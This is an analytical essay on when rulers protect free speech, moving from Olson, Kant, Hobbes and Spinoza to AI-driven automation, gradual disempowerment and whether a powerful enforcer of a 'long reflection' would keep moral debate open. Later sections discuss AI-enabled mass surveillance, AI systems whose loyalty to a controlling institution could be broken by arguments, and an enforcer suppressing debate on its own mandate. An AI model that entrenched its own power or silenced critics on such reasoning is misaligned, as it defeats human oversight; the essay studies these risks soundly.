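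Easterly also doubted that autocrats deserve much credit for good years. Using data on 150 countries from 1858 to 2004, he found that growth varied more within a single autocrat's time in office (a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points) than between autocrats (5.7). The difference between autocrats was partly luck, since a simulation in which leaders had no effect on growth still produced a standard deviation of 4.0 between them. This is a problem for Olson's theory, which implies that growth should depend on how long a ruler expects to last. A new ruler also can't easily copy the successes. In an earlier draft, Easterly noted that many had tried to imitate South Korea or Singapore without obvious success, and that economists still disagreed about whether free trade or state intervention had made those countries rich.

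His count doesn't test separation directly, because it groups autocrats who opened their markets with those who seized farms and banned trade. If most of the 80 autocracies that fell short of big success never tried separation, it could succeed more often than the 10% suggests. Settling this would require a count of every government that freed its markets and kept its censors, whatever happened afterwards, and nobody has done one.

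A single clear case is enough to show that a state can open its markets and keep control of speech, so the selection of cases matters less for that question. China has done both for more than four decades, Vietnam for four and Singapore for longer than either. A ruler can therefore have a productive economy without accepting dissent, at least over periods of that length.

It is still unknown how much controlling speech harms a market economy in the long run, and China's slowdown isn't enough to measure it. Growth has fallen from about 10% a year in the 2000s to about 5%, and the tightening of control since 2012 could be partly responsible. But China also has an ageing population, a collapsed property market and a trade conflict with the United States. Easterly's work suggests that growth would probably have slowed anyway, because unusually fast growth rarely lasts. He found that when a country's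 growth departed from the average in the five years after a leader died in office, about two-thirds of that departure disappeared over the following five years. In 2011 he already complained that forecasters expected China's pace to continue indefinitely.

Suppose censorship lowers China's annual growth rate by one percentage point. Nobody could confidently separate a loss of that size from the many other influences on growth, yet after 30 years it would leave the country about a quarter poorer than it could have been. The party might accept the loss even if it knew the figure. In the growth version of the speech model, the party expects to gain from censorship as long as it thinks free speech would add more than one percentage point to its yearly risk of losing power.

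## Rulers who cannot be overthrown or do not need their subjects' work

China's ruling party gains from censorship only if free speech would make it more likely to lose power. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow doesn't face that risk, so he gains from any speech that raises output. In the first version of the speech model, a patient, secure ruler would value his position at 1,333 if he silenced everyone, 1,667 if he freed only technical inquiry and 1,733 if he freed all speech. Unlike the rulers in the original example, he does best by freeing all speech.

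Security removes the fear that leads rulers to suppress speech, but it doesn't give them a reason to protect it. Once a secure ruler's engineers are free, freeing everyone else adds only 2 a year to a revenue of 50. He will therefore still silence mockers if he would give up more than 4% of his revenue to be spared mockery, and he wouldn't spend more than 2 a year protecting his critics from other people.

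### Kant's king and his army

Immanuel Kant, a professor in the Prussian city of Königsberg, argued in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) that a king with a strong army can safely let his subjects argue. Kant wanted people to be free at all times to make public use of their reason, which meant writing as a scholar for the reading public. He accepted tight limits on its private use, which meant speaking in a post one holds. An officer must carry out an order he thinks foolish, and a pastor must preach his church's doctrine to his congregation, but the officer may publish an essay about the army's mistakes and the pastor may print his objections to the doctrine.

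Kant summed up the king's side of the bargain as "Argue as much as you like, and about what you like, but obey!" He thought only a ruler who was enlightened, unafraid of shadows and in command of a large, disciplined army could say this, and that a free state could not dare to. He found it paradoxical that people with less civic freedom might have more room to think. He meant the freedom to argue to include politics, since he credited his own king, Frederick II, with knowing that subjects could safely publish proposals for a better constitution.

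Such a king need not fear argument because he has an army, but he would want argument, and protect those who engage in it, only because he is enlightened. Kant held that a king should stop one person from forcibly preventing another from seeking salvation in his own way, which means defending inquirers against third parties. Kant based this demand on the king's proper business and his reputation, and did not mention revenue.

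Frederick, who ruled from 1740 to 1786, only partly fitted Kant's description. In his first weeks as king he loosened the censorship of Berlin's newspapers and invited back the philosopher Christian Wolff, whom his father had expelled in 1723 on pain of hanging. He let people publish almost anything about religion, which he did not take seriously. But he soon tightened control of the newspapers, and in 1749 he set up a commission to read books before publication. In 1752 he ordered the public burning of a pamphlet in which Voltaire mocked the president of the Berlin Academy.

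The dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing complained in 1769 that freedom in Berlin amounted to the freedom to print silly attacks on religion. He wrote that anyone who spoke up there for the rights of subjects would soon discover how slavish the country was. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas quotes a decree from 1784, the year of Kant's essay, in which Frederick denied private persons the right to judge the laws and actions of rulers in public. Frederick evidently tolerated only the criticism he didn't mind, even though he had an army of nearly 200,000.

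The kings before and after Frederick the Great also had large armies. His father had built up the Prussian army, yet expelled Wolff, reportedly after hearing that Wolff's philosophy excused deserters. His nephew, Frederick William II, tightened the laws on religion and censorship in 1788, a year before the French Revolution gave kings a new reason to be afraid. In 1794 he rebuked Kant for his writings on religion and threatened him with unpleasant measures. Kant, who lived on a state salary, promised to stop and kept silent on religion until the king died in 1797. The army was still strong, so the new king's religious opinions explain the change better than a loss of security does.

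Kant predicted that free thought would make people more capable of acting freely and would eventually change the principles of government. He expected the state to welcome this, but a dynasty that planned to rule for centuries might hesitate to allow free thought for that reason.

### Hobbes and Spinoza on dangerous opinions

Thomas Hobbes and Baruch Spinoza disagreed about whether free speech makes a ruler less safe, a question central to both. Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. In chapter 19 he anticipated Olson by arguing that a monarch's private interest is the same as the public interest. He wrote that no king can be rich, glorious or secure if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to fight their enemies.

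Yet in chapter 18 Hobbes had already given the sovereign the right to judge which doctrines threaten the peace, who may address crowds and who should examine books before publication. He saw no conflict between the two chapters, because he thought that people act on their opinions and that the wrong opinions lead to civil war, which ruins kings and subjects alike. A monarch can consult experts of any rank in secret, which Hobbes counted as an advantage over government by assembly.

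In chapter 20 of his *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), Spinoza argued that suppressing opinions endangers the state. People can't stop thinking for themselves, so if the law forbids an opinion, they learn to say what they don't believe. Those who refuse to pretend are often the most honest citizens, and punishing them provokes resistance. A ruler is therefore safer if he punishes only actions. Spinoza made an exception for opinions that dissolve the agreement on which the state rests, such as the view that nobody need keep a promise. Like Kant, he expected a citizen who thought a law unreasonable to obey it while arguing for its repeal. The province of Holland banned the book in 1674.

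A ruler who cannot be overthrown does not need to ban seditious books to stay in power, as Hobbes advised, or to let them circulate, as Spinoza advised. Two of Spinoza's other points still apply to him. Spinoza thought the sciences and arts need free judgement, which matters to any ruler who taxes what they produce. Subjects who are used to lying also make poor informants, so even a secure king may never hear that his canal is silting up. Private counsel of the kind Hobbes recommended helps only if the counsellors have no reason to hide the truth.

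### How safe a ruler has to be

Few rulers are completely safe, so it matters how secure a ruler must be before he stops blocking change. One can work this out from the model behind Acemoglu and Robinson's finding about threatened elites, and apply the same reasoning to speech that raises output but also unsettles the ruler.

In the model, an innovation multiplies output by α, and citizens then decide whether to keep the ruler. Let µ be the advantage he has because he already holds power. Innovation erodes this advantage, so a ruler who blocks it keeps the larger advantage γµ, where γ is at least 1. But blocking also makes citizens keener to replace him, because a new ruler would give them the innovation. This lowers his chance of survival by α − 1. He innovates if

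α(½ + µ) ≥ ½ + γµ − (α − 1)

The left side is the ruler's chance of surviving if he innovates, multiplied by the extra output he would tax. The right side is his chance of surviving if he blocks innovation. Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1. The figures in the table are invented. They assume that the innovation raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and that γ = 3.

| Incumbent's advantage µ | Chance of survival if he innovates | Chance of survival if he blocks | Decision |
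|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Innovates |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Innovates |

A ruler innovates if he has no advantage, because citizens would probably remove him otherwise, and also if nobody can remove him, because he has nothing to fear. With these figures, he blocks innovation when µ is between about 0.08 and 0.41. At 0.41 he accepts a 9% chance of losing power in return for 10% more output, so he doesn't need to be completely safe to innovate.

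Acemoglu and Robinson used the model to interpret the spread of industry in the nineteenth century. British landowners, whose position the House of Lords protected, contributed little to industrialisation but did not resist it. Prussian landowners at first opposed factories in the east, partly because they feared socialism, but became more willing to accept them after an alliance with industrialists had secured their power. The less secure rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industry longer.

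The two economists admit that these interpretations are speculative. Britain's landowners had also diversified their wealth and had less to lose from change, so it is hard to isolate the effect of security there. Prussia at least suggests that the same group can become more tolerant of change as it becomes more secure.

The secure ruler in this model innovates partly because innovation costs him nothing. If it cost more than his share of the gain, he would refuse however safe he was, as Olson's ruler refuses to build a canal that returns too little. Acemoglu and Robinson show that a strong external threat makes rulers less likely to block development, because a backward country is easier to invade. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War and American pressure on Japan both seem to have had this effect. A ruler who is safe from foreign enemies as well as from his own subjects lacks this incentive.

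### Security that depends on watching people

An army can protect a ruler without monitoring what his subjects write. Kant's king could ignore a pamphlet because his soldiers would put down any riot it caused. A ruler who relies on surveillance has to find the rioters before they gather, so his agents must read what people write and see what they look up. People who know this may avoid subjects that look suspicious, even if the ruler doesn't mind their interest in them.

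In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism fell by about 20% after the revelations, although nobody had threatened to punish people for reading them. Some of the drop may reflect fading interest in the topics, but its timing suggests that many readers avoided the articles out of caution.

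The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) found that in places where the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had recruited more informers, people trusted each other less and earned less long after reunification. Neither study measures scientific research, but surveillance could discourage it too, because engineers who study how power grids fail and historians who study coups read much of the same material as saboteurs and plotters.

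A ruler might accept very large losses of this kind. In the speech model, when technical inquiry is free, the patient ruler faces a 2.5% yearly risk of losing power and values his position at 909. If surveillance removed that risk entirely, he would be no worse off even if output fell from 125 to about 68. No study suggests that surveillance does that much damage, so on these figures he would choose it. Even if he then announced that everyone was free to speak, he could still hear very little.

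More accurate surveillance might reduce this problem, since a ruler who could reliably tell the historian from the plotter could leave the historian alone, and even promise to do so. But the historian, like the investor with a factory, has no court that could hold the ruler to that promise. She also can't see what his agents count as suspicious, so it is safer to study something else.

### When subjects produce nothing to tax

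A ruler may have little interest in his subjects' output because his income comes from somewhere else. In the press-freedom model of Egorov and colleagues, a ruler allows free media, which make officials work harder and so raise his tax revenue, only if his resource income R is below a limit. If his subjects produce nothing taxable whether officials work or not, this benefit disappears and the condition becomes

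R ≤ −c / [(1 − a)(1 − v)]

Here c is the cost of making officials work, a is the strength of elections and v is the chance that the ruler's policy is right. The right side is negative and resource income can't be, so the ruler always censors. With the figures used earlier, the limit falls from 100 to −20. If he receives 100 from his resources, censorship is worth 100 to him and free media are worth 88.

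The limit is negative only because the formula still counts the officials' bonus as a cost to the ruler. A ruler who gained nothing from the officials' work would stop paying the bonus, and the limit would rise to zero. He would then censor if he had any income at all, since free media would add a 10% risk of losing it without benefiting him. As before, the exception is a country whose elections expose every mistake.

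He would start to censor well before his subjects' output reached zero. The limit falls to 40 when they produce half as much as before and to zero when they produce a sixth as much. His other income may also be growing. If machines replace his subjects and bring in as much revenue as he loses in tax, he begins to censor once his subjects' output has fallen to about 38% of its old level. If the machines bring in ten times what he loses, he begins at about 81%.

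In one version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler has a fixed income from sources such as land. He is more likely to block change when this income is large and his workers have little human capital. If innovation makes him easier to remove, he accepts it only once technology has reached a certain level, which rises without limit as human capital falls towards zero.

### The argument from automated labour

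In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that artificial intelligence could put every government in the position of an oil state. In their account, states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A state that lives on its citizens' work has reason to build schools, run reliable courts and "protect speech and the flow of information", because these make people more productive. If machines could do all the work better and more cheaply, the state would collect its revenue from the companies that owned them. It would then lack the stake in its citizens' output on which Olson's argument depends, and these investments would no longer pay.

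Drago and Laine cite a comparison of two oil states by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both poor in the 1970s, and both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per head a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did.

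Oman's sultan did not extend his generosity to critics. Omani law punishes people who insult the sultan, and his government had good reason to give possible rebels clinics but not a free press. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would secure even clinics in an automated economy, because a regime can take back its concessions once the danger has passed. They also expect states with advanced AI to spot nearly all serious threats, and they think armed drones could make uprisings hopeless.

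Drago and Laine offer Norway as a better example, since its people have benefited from its oil wealth. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. They cite research in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the problem, which implies that democratic institutions have to exist before machines can replace people's work.

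Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a wider process they call gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains that they contrast it with scenarios in which people suddenly lose control of AI. They argue that states funded by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to represent their citizens. These states will also have far more influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to organise in response.

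### How strong the argument is

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, called liberal democracy an "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with each other. The governments of China, Vietnam and Singapore got productive workers while keeping tight control of politics, which counts against the claim that those citizens had to be free. Automation would therefore remove a ruler's economic reason to protect engineers and physicians, but it would change less for opposition leaders, whom the ruler had little economic reason to protect in the first place.

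The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he recalls Mitt Romney's remarks about "the 47%", the Americans who paid no federal income tax when Romney ran for president in 2012 but could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people have some influence because they can strike, rebel or vote, and because the system depends on their work, which he expects to change.

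His example suggests that elections can protect people who bring in little revenue. This fits the media model, in which a ruler gains less from censorship where elections are strong. But someone has to keep elections strong, and a government with a large independent income would have more reason to weaken them.

Another objection is that people will own property even if nobody pays them to work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the argument for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated, because a small fraction of people will still earn a large income from capital they own. A ruler who taxed that income would have an interest in keeping their property productive. But a data centre's output does not depend on whether its owner speaks, so this interest gives the ruler no reason to let the owner speak, let alone to listen to people who own nothing.

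Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a human. Drago and Laine consider teaching, since most parents would probably still want human teachers. They argue that this demand won't fund schools if the state gains nothing from educated workers and parents have no wages. Their argument is weaker for rich families, who could pay teachers themselves, but a few thousand private tutors would add little to a ruler's revenue.

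*Why do we need social singularity?* notes that the gradual scenarios all assume that AI will keep improving. If progress stopped early, rulers would still need many of their subjects. But in the media model, a ruler with enough income from machines starts to censor while people still do most of their old work, so a halt might come too late to protect a free press, even if it saved most people's jobs.

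The ruler of an automated economy might also need critics. If the systems that run a power grid sent him false reports, he would have the same problem as with the engineer and the canal, and he would want someone to check them. But he could use a small technical staff or other machines for this, without allowing newspapers that the public can read.

### Four kinds of ruler

A ruler can be in four positions, depending on which of the two conditions hold. The table describes what a ruler would do out of material self-interest, except where it mentions speech that offends him.

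| | Needs his subjects' work | Does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Can be overthrown | Suppresses political dissent, above all organising. Tolerates moral argument that attracts few followers. Protects commercial information, technical inquiry and some criticism of officials, if they bring in more than protection costs. | Suppresses dissent, criticism of officials and any inquiry that might help opponents. Tolerates speech that nobody could use against him. Protects only the experts who maintain his source of income. |
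| Cannot be overthrown | Suppresses calls for strikes and speech that offends him. Tolerates most dissent and moral inquiry. Protects commercial information, technical inquiry and criticism of officials, if they bring in more than protection costs. | Suppresses only speech that offends him. Tolerates the rest. Protects no speech. |

Frederick's Prussia came fairly close to the bottom left of the table, where the ruler cannot be overthrown but needs his subjects' work. The oil monarchies are close to the top right, where the ruler does not need that work but can be overthrown. No ruler has yet reached the bottom right, where neither limit applies, because even a ruler with unlimited oil has needed soldiers and police, who can change sides. Machines that replaced soldiers and police would make a ruler harder to overthrow and less dependent on his subjects.

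People may not be free to speak even under a ruler who has no practical reason to silence them because he cannot be overthrown and does not need their work. He also has no reason to interfere when a mob wrecks a printing press or a powerful company drives a critic out of her home. If people have no wages, they may depend on him for food and housing, and then he can frighten them without employing censors. They would have to guess what offends him, as Kant did when he depended on a king for his salary. The next ruler could also have completely different opinions, as happened in Prussia in 1786.

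The order in which a ruler gained security and independence would also matter. If machines replaced his soldiers and police first, he would be safe while he still needed his subjects' work, so he would have reason to protect their research and little reason to fear their opinions. If machines replaced workers first, he would spend years not needing his subjects' work but still at risk of being overthrown, when he has the most to lose from speech and the least to gain. By the time nobody could overthrow him, he would already have a working system of censorship and subjects who had learned to keep quiet. He would no longer need the system but might well keep it, because he would gain almost nothing by giving it up.

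## Whether an enforcer would protect a long reflection

A power that nobody can overthrow and that does not depend on its subjects' work has no material reason to protect their speech. A long reflection would probably need an enforcer with nearly this much independence, and that enforcer would have to keep moral argument open for centuries.

### Time to work out what matters

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then take time to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then start creating it. He called the middle stage the long reflection. He guessed that it would be worth spending centuries on it before making any major irreversible change. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue, much as they did during the Renaissance. EA Forum's *Long reflection*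 lists longer periods that other writers have suggested, including tens of thousands of years, "thousands or millions of years", and the million years that the philosopher William MacAskill once mentioned.

MacAskill's case for waiting starts from how wrong people have been about morality before. In an interview reproduced at length in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he pointed out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery, because it let some people live well. People today probably hold views that are just as bad without knowing it. MacAskill thought that if civilisation could last billions of years, ten thousand years of argument would be like the few minutes a person might spend choosing a career.

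In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill added some conditions for the long reflection. He wanted many different cultures, fairly free migration between them, and protection against any one culture growing strong enough to conquer the rest. He also wanted to discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power.

Ord wanted people to be confident, though not necessarily completely certain, about the broad shape of their aims before each step they might be unable to undo. Until then, he suggested, they should avoid lock-in, meaning changes that are almost impossible to reverse.

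### Why somebody would have to guard it

A rule against settling other galaxies works only if everyone keeps it. Suppose several groups could each send out ships. A group that leaves first gains 100. If everyone waits until the reflection ends, each gains 150, because by then they know what is worth doing. A group that waits while another leaves gets nothing.

If a group has 10 rivals and each has a 2% chance of leaving early, the chance that they all wait is 82%. Waiting is then worth about 123, so the group waits too. With 30 rivals, the chance falls to 55%, waiting is worth about 82, and the group does better by leaving. Its rivals can make the same calculation, so they leave as well.

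Stocker used this kind of reasoning in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* to conclude that only authoritarian institutions could keep a long reflection going. He thought that if breaking it were in people's selfish interest, and everybody knew this, the chance of finishing would be zero. That is too strong, since the group with 10 rivals waits even without an enforcer. But an enforcer would make waiting much safer. If it stopped nine attempts in ten, leaving early would be worth only 10, and even a group with 30 rivals would wait.

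Another reason for an enforcer is protection against weapons. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect civilisation against many kinds of dangerous invention. He thought this reason was only as strong as the probability that such inventions exist.

AI could make an enforcer of this kind affordable. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Eight advanced chips, which rented together for about $10 an hour in 2022, could probably do as much computation as a human brain. At that price, having an AI watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. If prices fell a hundredfold, which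 would fit the pace of some past decades, it would cost less than $900 a year.

### Stocker's and Hanson's objections

Stocker's main objection is that humanity might have to answer one of the long reflection's questions before the reflection begins. The only way to remove the risk of nuclear war might be to create a world government or let one state hold all the nuclear weapons. But whether to create such a power is exactly the kind of question the reflection is supposed to answer.

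A reader asked how anyone could stop people from acting alone, and MichaelA replied that a civilisation safe enough to start reflecting would probably have found some answer already. This makes the enforcer seem less like an extra requirement of the reflection, but it doesn't answer Stocker's objection, because the enforcer would still hold power before anyone had debated it. Ord would presumably reply that people should set up the enforcer so that they can change it later. He compared the commitments he had in mind to constitutions, which people can amend but only with difficulty.

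Stocker also uses MacAskill's example against him. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of the long reflection might defend whatever their own society depends on, including the enforcer.

The economist Robin Hanson called the whole proposal "a spectacularly bad idea" in a blog post, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). The extracts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* give his reasons. He argued that many small changes in how people live add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing them for centuries would take far more control than preventing a few disasters such as nuclear war, and Hanson thought that much control would deserve to be called world government. People would get used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small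 group could veto that, and the reflection might never end.

In the discussion of Hanson's post, one reader answered that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse if it kept a core of truth-seeking and forbade changes that are impossible to reverse even in principle. That would need a much less intrusive enforcer. Another reader accepted that the reflection might never end but preferred this to extinction. Neither reply removes the danger of a veto. A third reader noted that most societies in history changed very little, which suggests that people could tolerate a static world, but also that they might not try very hard to leave it.

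Hanson's worry about world government goes beyond the long reflection. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he wrote that existing forms of government seem too incompetent to run a whole world for long. He most feared a competent world government with bad values. An enforcer would have to be very competent to do its job for centuries, so whether it protected the reflection would depend on its values.

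A shorter reflection might need less of all this, but it would need open debate as much as a long one. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *For A Deep Reflection* that AI could soon do more thinking in a few years than people could do in a thousand. Stocker had already considered a fast reflection by computer and objected that people might make irreversible mistakes while they were still building it. A reader of the essay argued that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against the world. If each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, an argument of 50 steps has only about a 36% chance of being sound, however fast the machine. Critics who are free to attack any step would catch some of these mistakes.

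### What the enforcer would gain and lose

Olson's argument implies that an enforcer funded by taxes has a reason to protect medical research, because healthy people produce more, but almost no reason to protect moral inquiry. For example, an argument that nobody may create minds that suffer adds nothing to output and might lead to the closure of a profitable industry.

People engaged in moral inquiry could also conclude that the enforcer should step down. Take the patient ruler of the speech model, who collects 40 a year and discounts the future at 3%, and suppose that nobody can overthrow him. His position is worth 1,333. Now suppose that he has bound himself to resign if those taking part in the reflection decide that he should, and that open debate about his mandate creates a 1% chance of this verdict each year. His position is then worth 1,000, so debate would have to raise his revenue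 by a third to make up for the risk. The chance of the verdict is 63% within a century and 95% within three.

An enforcer suited to the job would have to care about the distant future, so it would be far more patient than this. If it discounted the future at 0.1% a year, its position would be worth 40,000 without the debate and about 3,640 with it. So if an enforcer values its own power, the patience that makes it a good guard also gives it more reason to silence the debate.

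If the enforcer has not committed to following the reflection's conclusions, they can't hurt it, and it can let people say what they like. But then the conclusions are only advice. People might spend 500 years working out how society should be ordered and conclude that nobody should hold the enforcer's power, and the enforcer could ignore them. This is Kant's bargain, in which subjects may argue as long as they obey.

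In an intermediate case, the enforcer has promised nothing, but arguments might persuade its guards. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution with overwhelming military and economic power, served by AI systems that share its goals. They expect that it would mostly need to control dangerous weapons and unauthorised space travel. It could leave ideas alone, because people persuaded by them couldn't threaten it. But if the AI systems' loyalty depended on never meeting certain arguments, the institution would have a reason to stop people from inventing or spreading those arguments. Finnveden and colleagues think such fragile loyalty is unlikely. If it did occur, moral philosophy would be especially dangerous to the institution, because a good enough argument could end the loyalty of all its AI systems.

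An enforcer also gains if the reflection never finishes, since its job ends when the reflection does. It could keep the reflection going without silencing anybody, for example by funding another century of work on some unsolved problem, which the philosophers would probably welcome.

### One barred question

Suppose an enforcer builds hospitals and pays for professorships in ethics. Researchers may publish what they like about cancer, about how many people there should be, and about the rights of minds that don't exist yet. The enforcer's only rule is that nobody may discuss whether it should hold power, for how long, or on what terms. This restriction seems small, since it bans only one question out of thousands.

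One of the permitted questions is whether settlers in distant galaxies may create artificial minds designed to obey them. Suppose there are ten good arguments about this, six against and four in favour. People start at even odds, and each argument doubles the odds of the conclusion it supports. Somebody who hears all ten ends up at odds of 4 to 1 against, or 80% confident that settlers may not create such minds.

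Four of the six arguments against creating such minds rely on the principle that nobody may hold power over others without their consent. By that principle the enforcer's own power is wrong too, so nobody can defend the principle in print. People now hear two arguments against and four in favour, and they put the chance that creating such minds is wrong at 20%. The enforcer's rule has reversed the answer, even though the enforcer has no opinion about distant galaxies.

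Readers know about the rule and could try to correct for it, but they don't know how many arguments it has removed. A reader who guesses that it hasn't removed any good arguments stays at 20%, while one who guesses that it has removed eight arguments against goes to 98%. Only a reader who guesses four gets back to 80%, and she can't show anyone else that she is right.

The rule also makes a test that MacAskill proposed unreliable. He hoped that well-informed people with plenty of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and said that if they didn't, he would be more doubtful that one exists. Under the rule, people might well converge on 20% because they have all heard the same six arguments, and their agreement would look like evidence that they had found the truth.

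Medical research is safer, but not completely safe. A study might find that constant surveillance is a main cause of depression, which could be read as criticism of the enforcer who orders the surveillance. Researchers who are good at noticing such connections may move to other subjects, as talented Italian scholars did when the Church began to ban books.

The rule would do little harm to inquiry into some questions, such as whether insects feel pain, that probably have no bearing on who should govern. It would do the most harm where arguments depend on general principles about power, consent, obedience or the interests of people who can't object, and much of the purpose of a long reflection depends on such principles.

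The rule would also prevent people from deciding that the reflection is over. The enforcer's mandate ends with the reflection, so arguing that humanity has thought for long enough means arguing for an end to that mandate. Hanson feared that a small group might use a veto to keep the reflection going for ever, but under this rule it could continue without any vote.

### Motives other than revenue

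An enforcer might protect moral inquiry out of curiosity. Frederick the Great liked philosophers and invited back one whom his father had threatened to hang. But a curious ruler protects only the topics that interest him, and he can often satisfy his curiosity in private. An enforcer with advanced AI could have its machines debate its mandate without letting the public hear the debate.

Reputation gives an enforcer a reason to look open. A ruler may care what his neighbours think of him, but a power that governs the whole world has no neighbours and could care only what its subjects or posterity think. It would get most of the credit for openness by holding large, well-publicised debates on remote questions. If it also kept the archives, it could influence what posterity learned about the questions it had banned.

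An ideology of free inquiry would be a better protection, since an enforcer that held it would defend debate even against its own interests. Among human rulers, such beliefs can end with a reign, as they did in Prussia in 1786. AI might solve this problem. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution could store its values in AI minds and preserve them for millions of years. If a mind's values seemed to change after it learned something, the institution could restart an earlier copy and ask it to judge whether the later one had gone astray.

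The same method would protect any ideology equally well. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could keep even an incoherent set of values stable by preventing philosophical progress. If the institution's ideology included a mistake about free inquiry, such as forbidding inquiry into its own mandate, the earlier copies would defend the mistake too.

The most promising motive is a wish to have the correct values. An enforcer that wanted to do what is right but didn't know what that was would need other people's arguments. But an enforcer that only wants to hear that it is already right may behave the same way at first.

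Suppose that acting on the right values is worth 100, acting on the wrong ones is worth nothing, and open inquiry would show whether the enforcer's values are right. An enforcer that wants the truth gains 100 whenever inquiry corrects a mistake. One that wants confirmation gains 10 from hearing that it was right and loses 50 from hearing that it was wrong.

| How sure the enforcer is of its present values | What inquiry is worth if it wants the truth | What inquiry is worth if it wants confirmation |
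|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 9.4 |
| 70% | 30 | −8 |

Both enforcers allow debate when they are 99% sure, and the one that wants confirmation is much keener to allow it. If somebody then publishes a strong objection and both enforcers' confidence falls to 70%, the one that wants confirmation closes the debate, while the other has more reason than before to keep it open. So people learn little about which kind of enforcer they have from years of open debate while it is confident. They would learn more from what it did after first losing a serious argument, but by then it might be too late to choose another.

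The table also shows that an enforcer has to doubt itself as well as want the truth. A sincere enforcer that is 99% sure gains only 1 from inquiry, so it would close the debate if the downside of keeping it open were greater than that. Bentham's Bulldog gives a good reason for doubt. People a few hundred years ago also thought their morals were sound, and if they had settled space, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy.

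Powerful people may get little help in doubting themselves. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, warns that a lone dictator might be surrounded by yes-men who depend on him completely. People without power could still speak up for unusual values, but they might not press hard if they relied on the goodwill of the powerful. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* is more hopeful about what a dictator would come to value after long reflection. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.) But it sets a low bar, arguing that a dictator's traits would not make the result worse than extrapolating from a random non-human mammal. It also assumes that the dictator reflects, which an enforcer might never do.

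An enforcer that doubts itself for fear of being wrong could also fear the public's errors. Suppose the debate wrongly concluded that the enforcer should be removed, and the next group to take power sent out ships or built a terrible weapon. To prevent this, an enforcer with good intentions might ban debate about whether it should stay in power. This is probably the best argument for a ban, but it depends on treating debate and action as the same thing. The enforcer could let people debate its mandate at any time and require a delay of several years before anyone acted on the conclusion, so that critics had time to find any mistake.

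### Dividing the enforcer

Since no motive is fully reliable, it would be safer if somebody else could make the enforcer keep debate open. Other enforcers are the obvious candidates. Olson thought England got independent courts because no faction was strong enough to rule alone. Several powers that guarded the reflection together might restrain each other similarly.

Suppose that each enforcer has a 30% chance of wanting to silence its critics, and that critics can take refuge with any enforcer that doesn't. Each also has a 1% chance of single-handedly ending the reflection, for instance by sending out ships. If all these chances are independent, a single enforcer preserves an open reflection 69% of the time. Four enforcers do so 95% of the time, because critics have no refuge only if all four want to silence them. With ten, the figure falls to 90%, because there are more enforcers that could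 end the reflection.

The result depends heavily on the enforcers deciding independently. If all four came from one company or one government, they would probably make the same decision about critics, and the figure would drop to about 67%. Forethought's essay acknowledges the same weakness in its own argument. It estimates that most of the benefit of having rivals to argue with comes from increasing the number of people who hold power from one to somewhere between 10 and 100, if they differ from each other as much as people picked at random. A small group that seized power would be much more alike. The benefit also depends on the powerful spending time with each other, and not only with flattering friends and AI systems.

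Taking other benefits and risks into account, the essay puts the best number between 10,000 and a million. That is much higher than in the example, mainly because the essay treats it as rather unlikely that one person would destroy a great deal of value. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* takes the opposite view. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) It argues that if many people had very powerful AI, preventing disaster would require watching all of them, and whoever did the watching would hold concentrated power again. This is a strong objection to giving everyone such AI, but a weaker one to having four enforcers, which could watch each other.

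### Fixed terms and rewards

An enforcer with a fixed term would lose less from debate about the mandate. If the patient ruler had only 20 years left, his position would be worth about 595, and a 1% yearly chance of an early verdict against him would reduce this to about 544. He would lose 9% of the position's value, compared with 25% for a permanent ruler, so he would have less reason to silence anyone.

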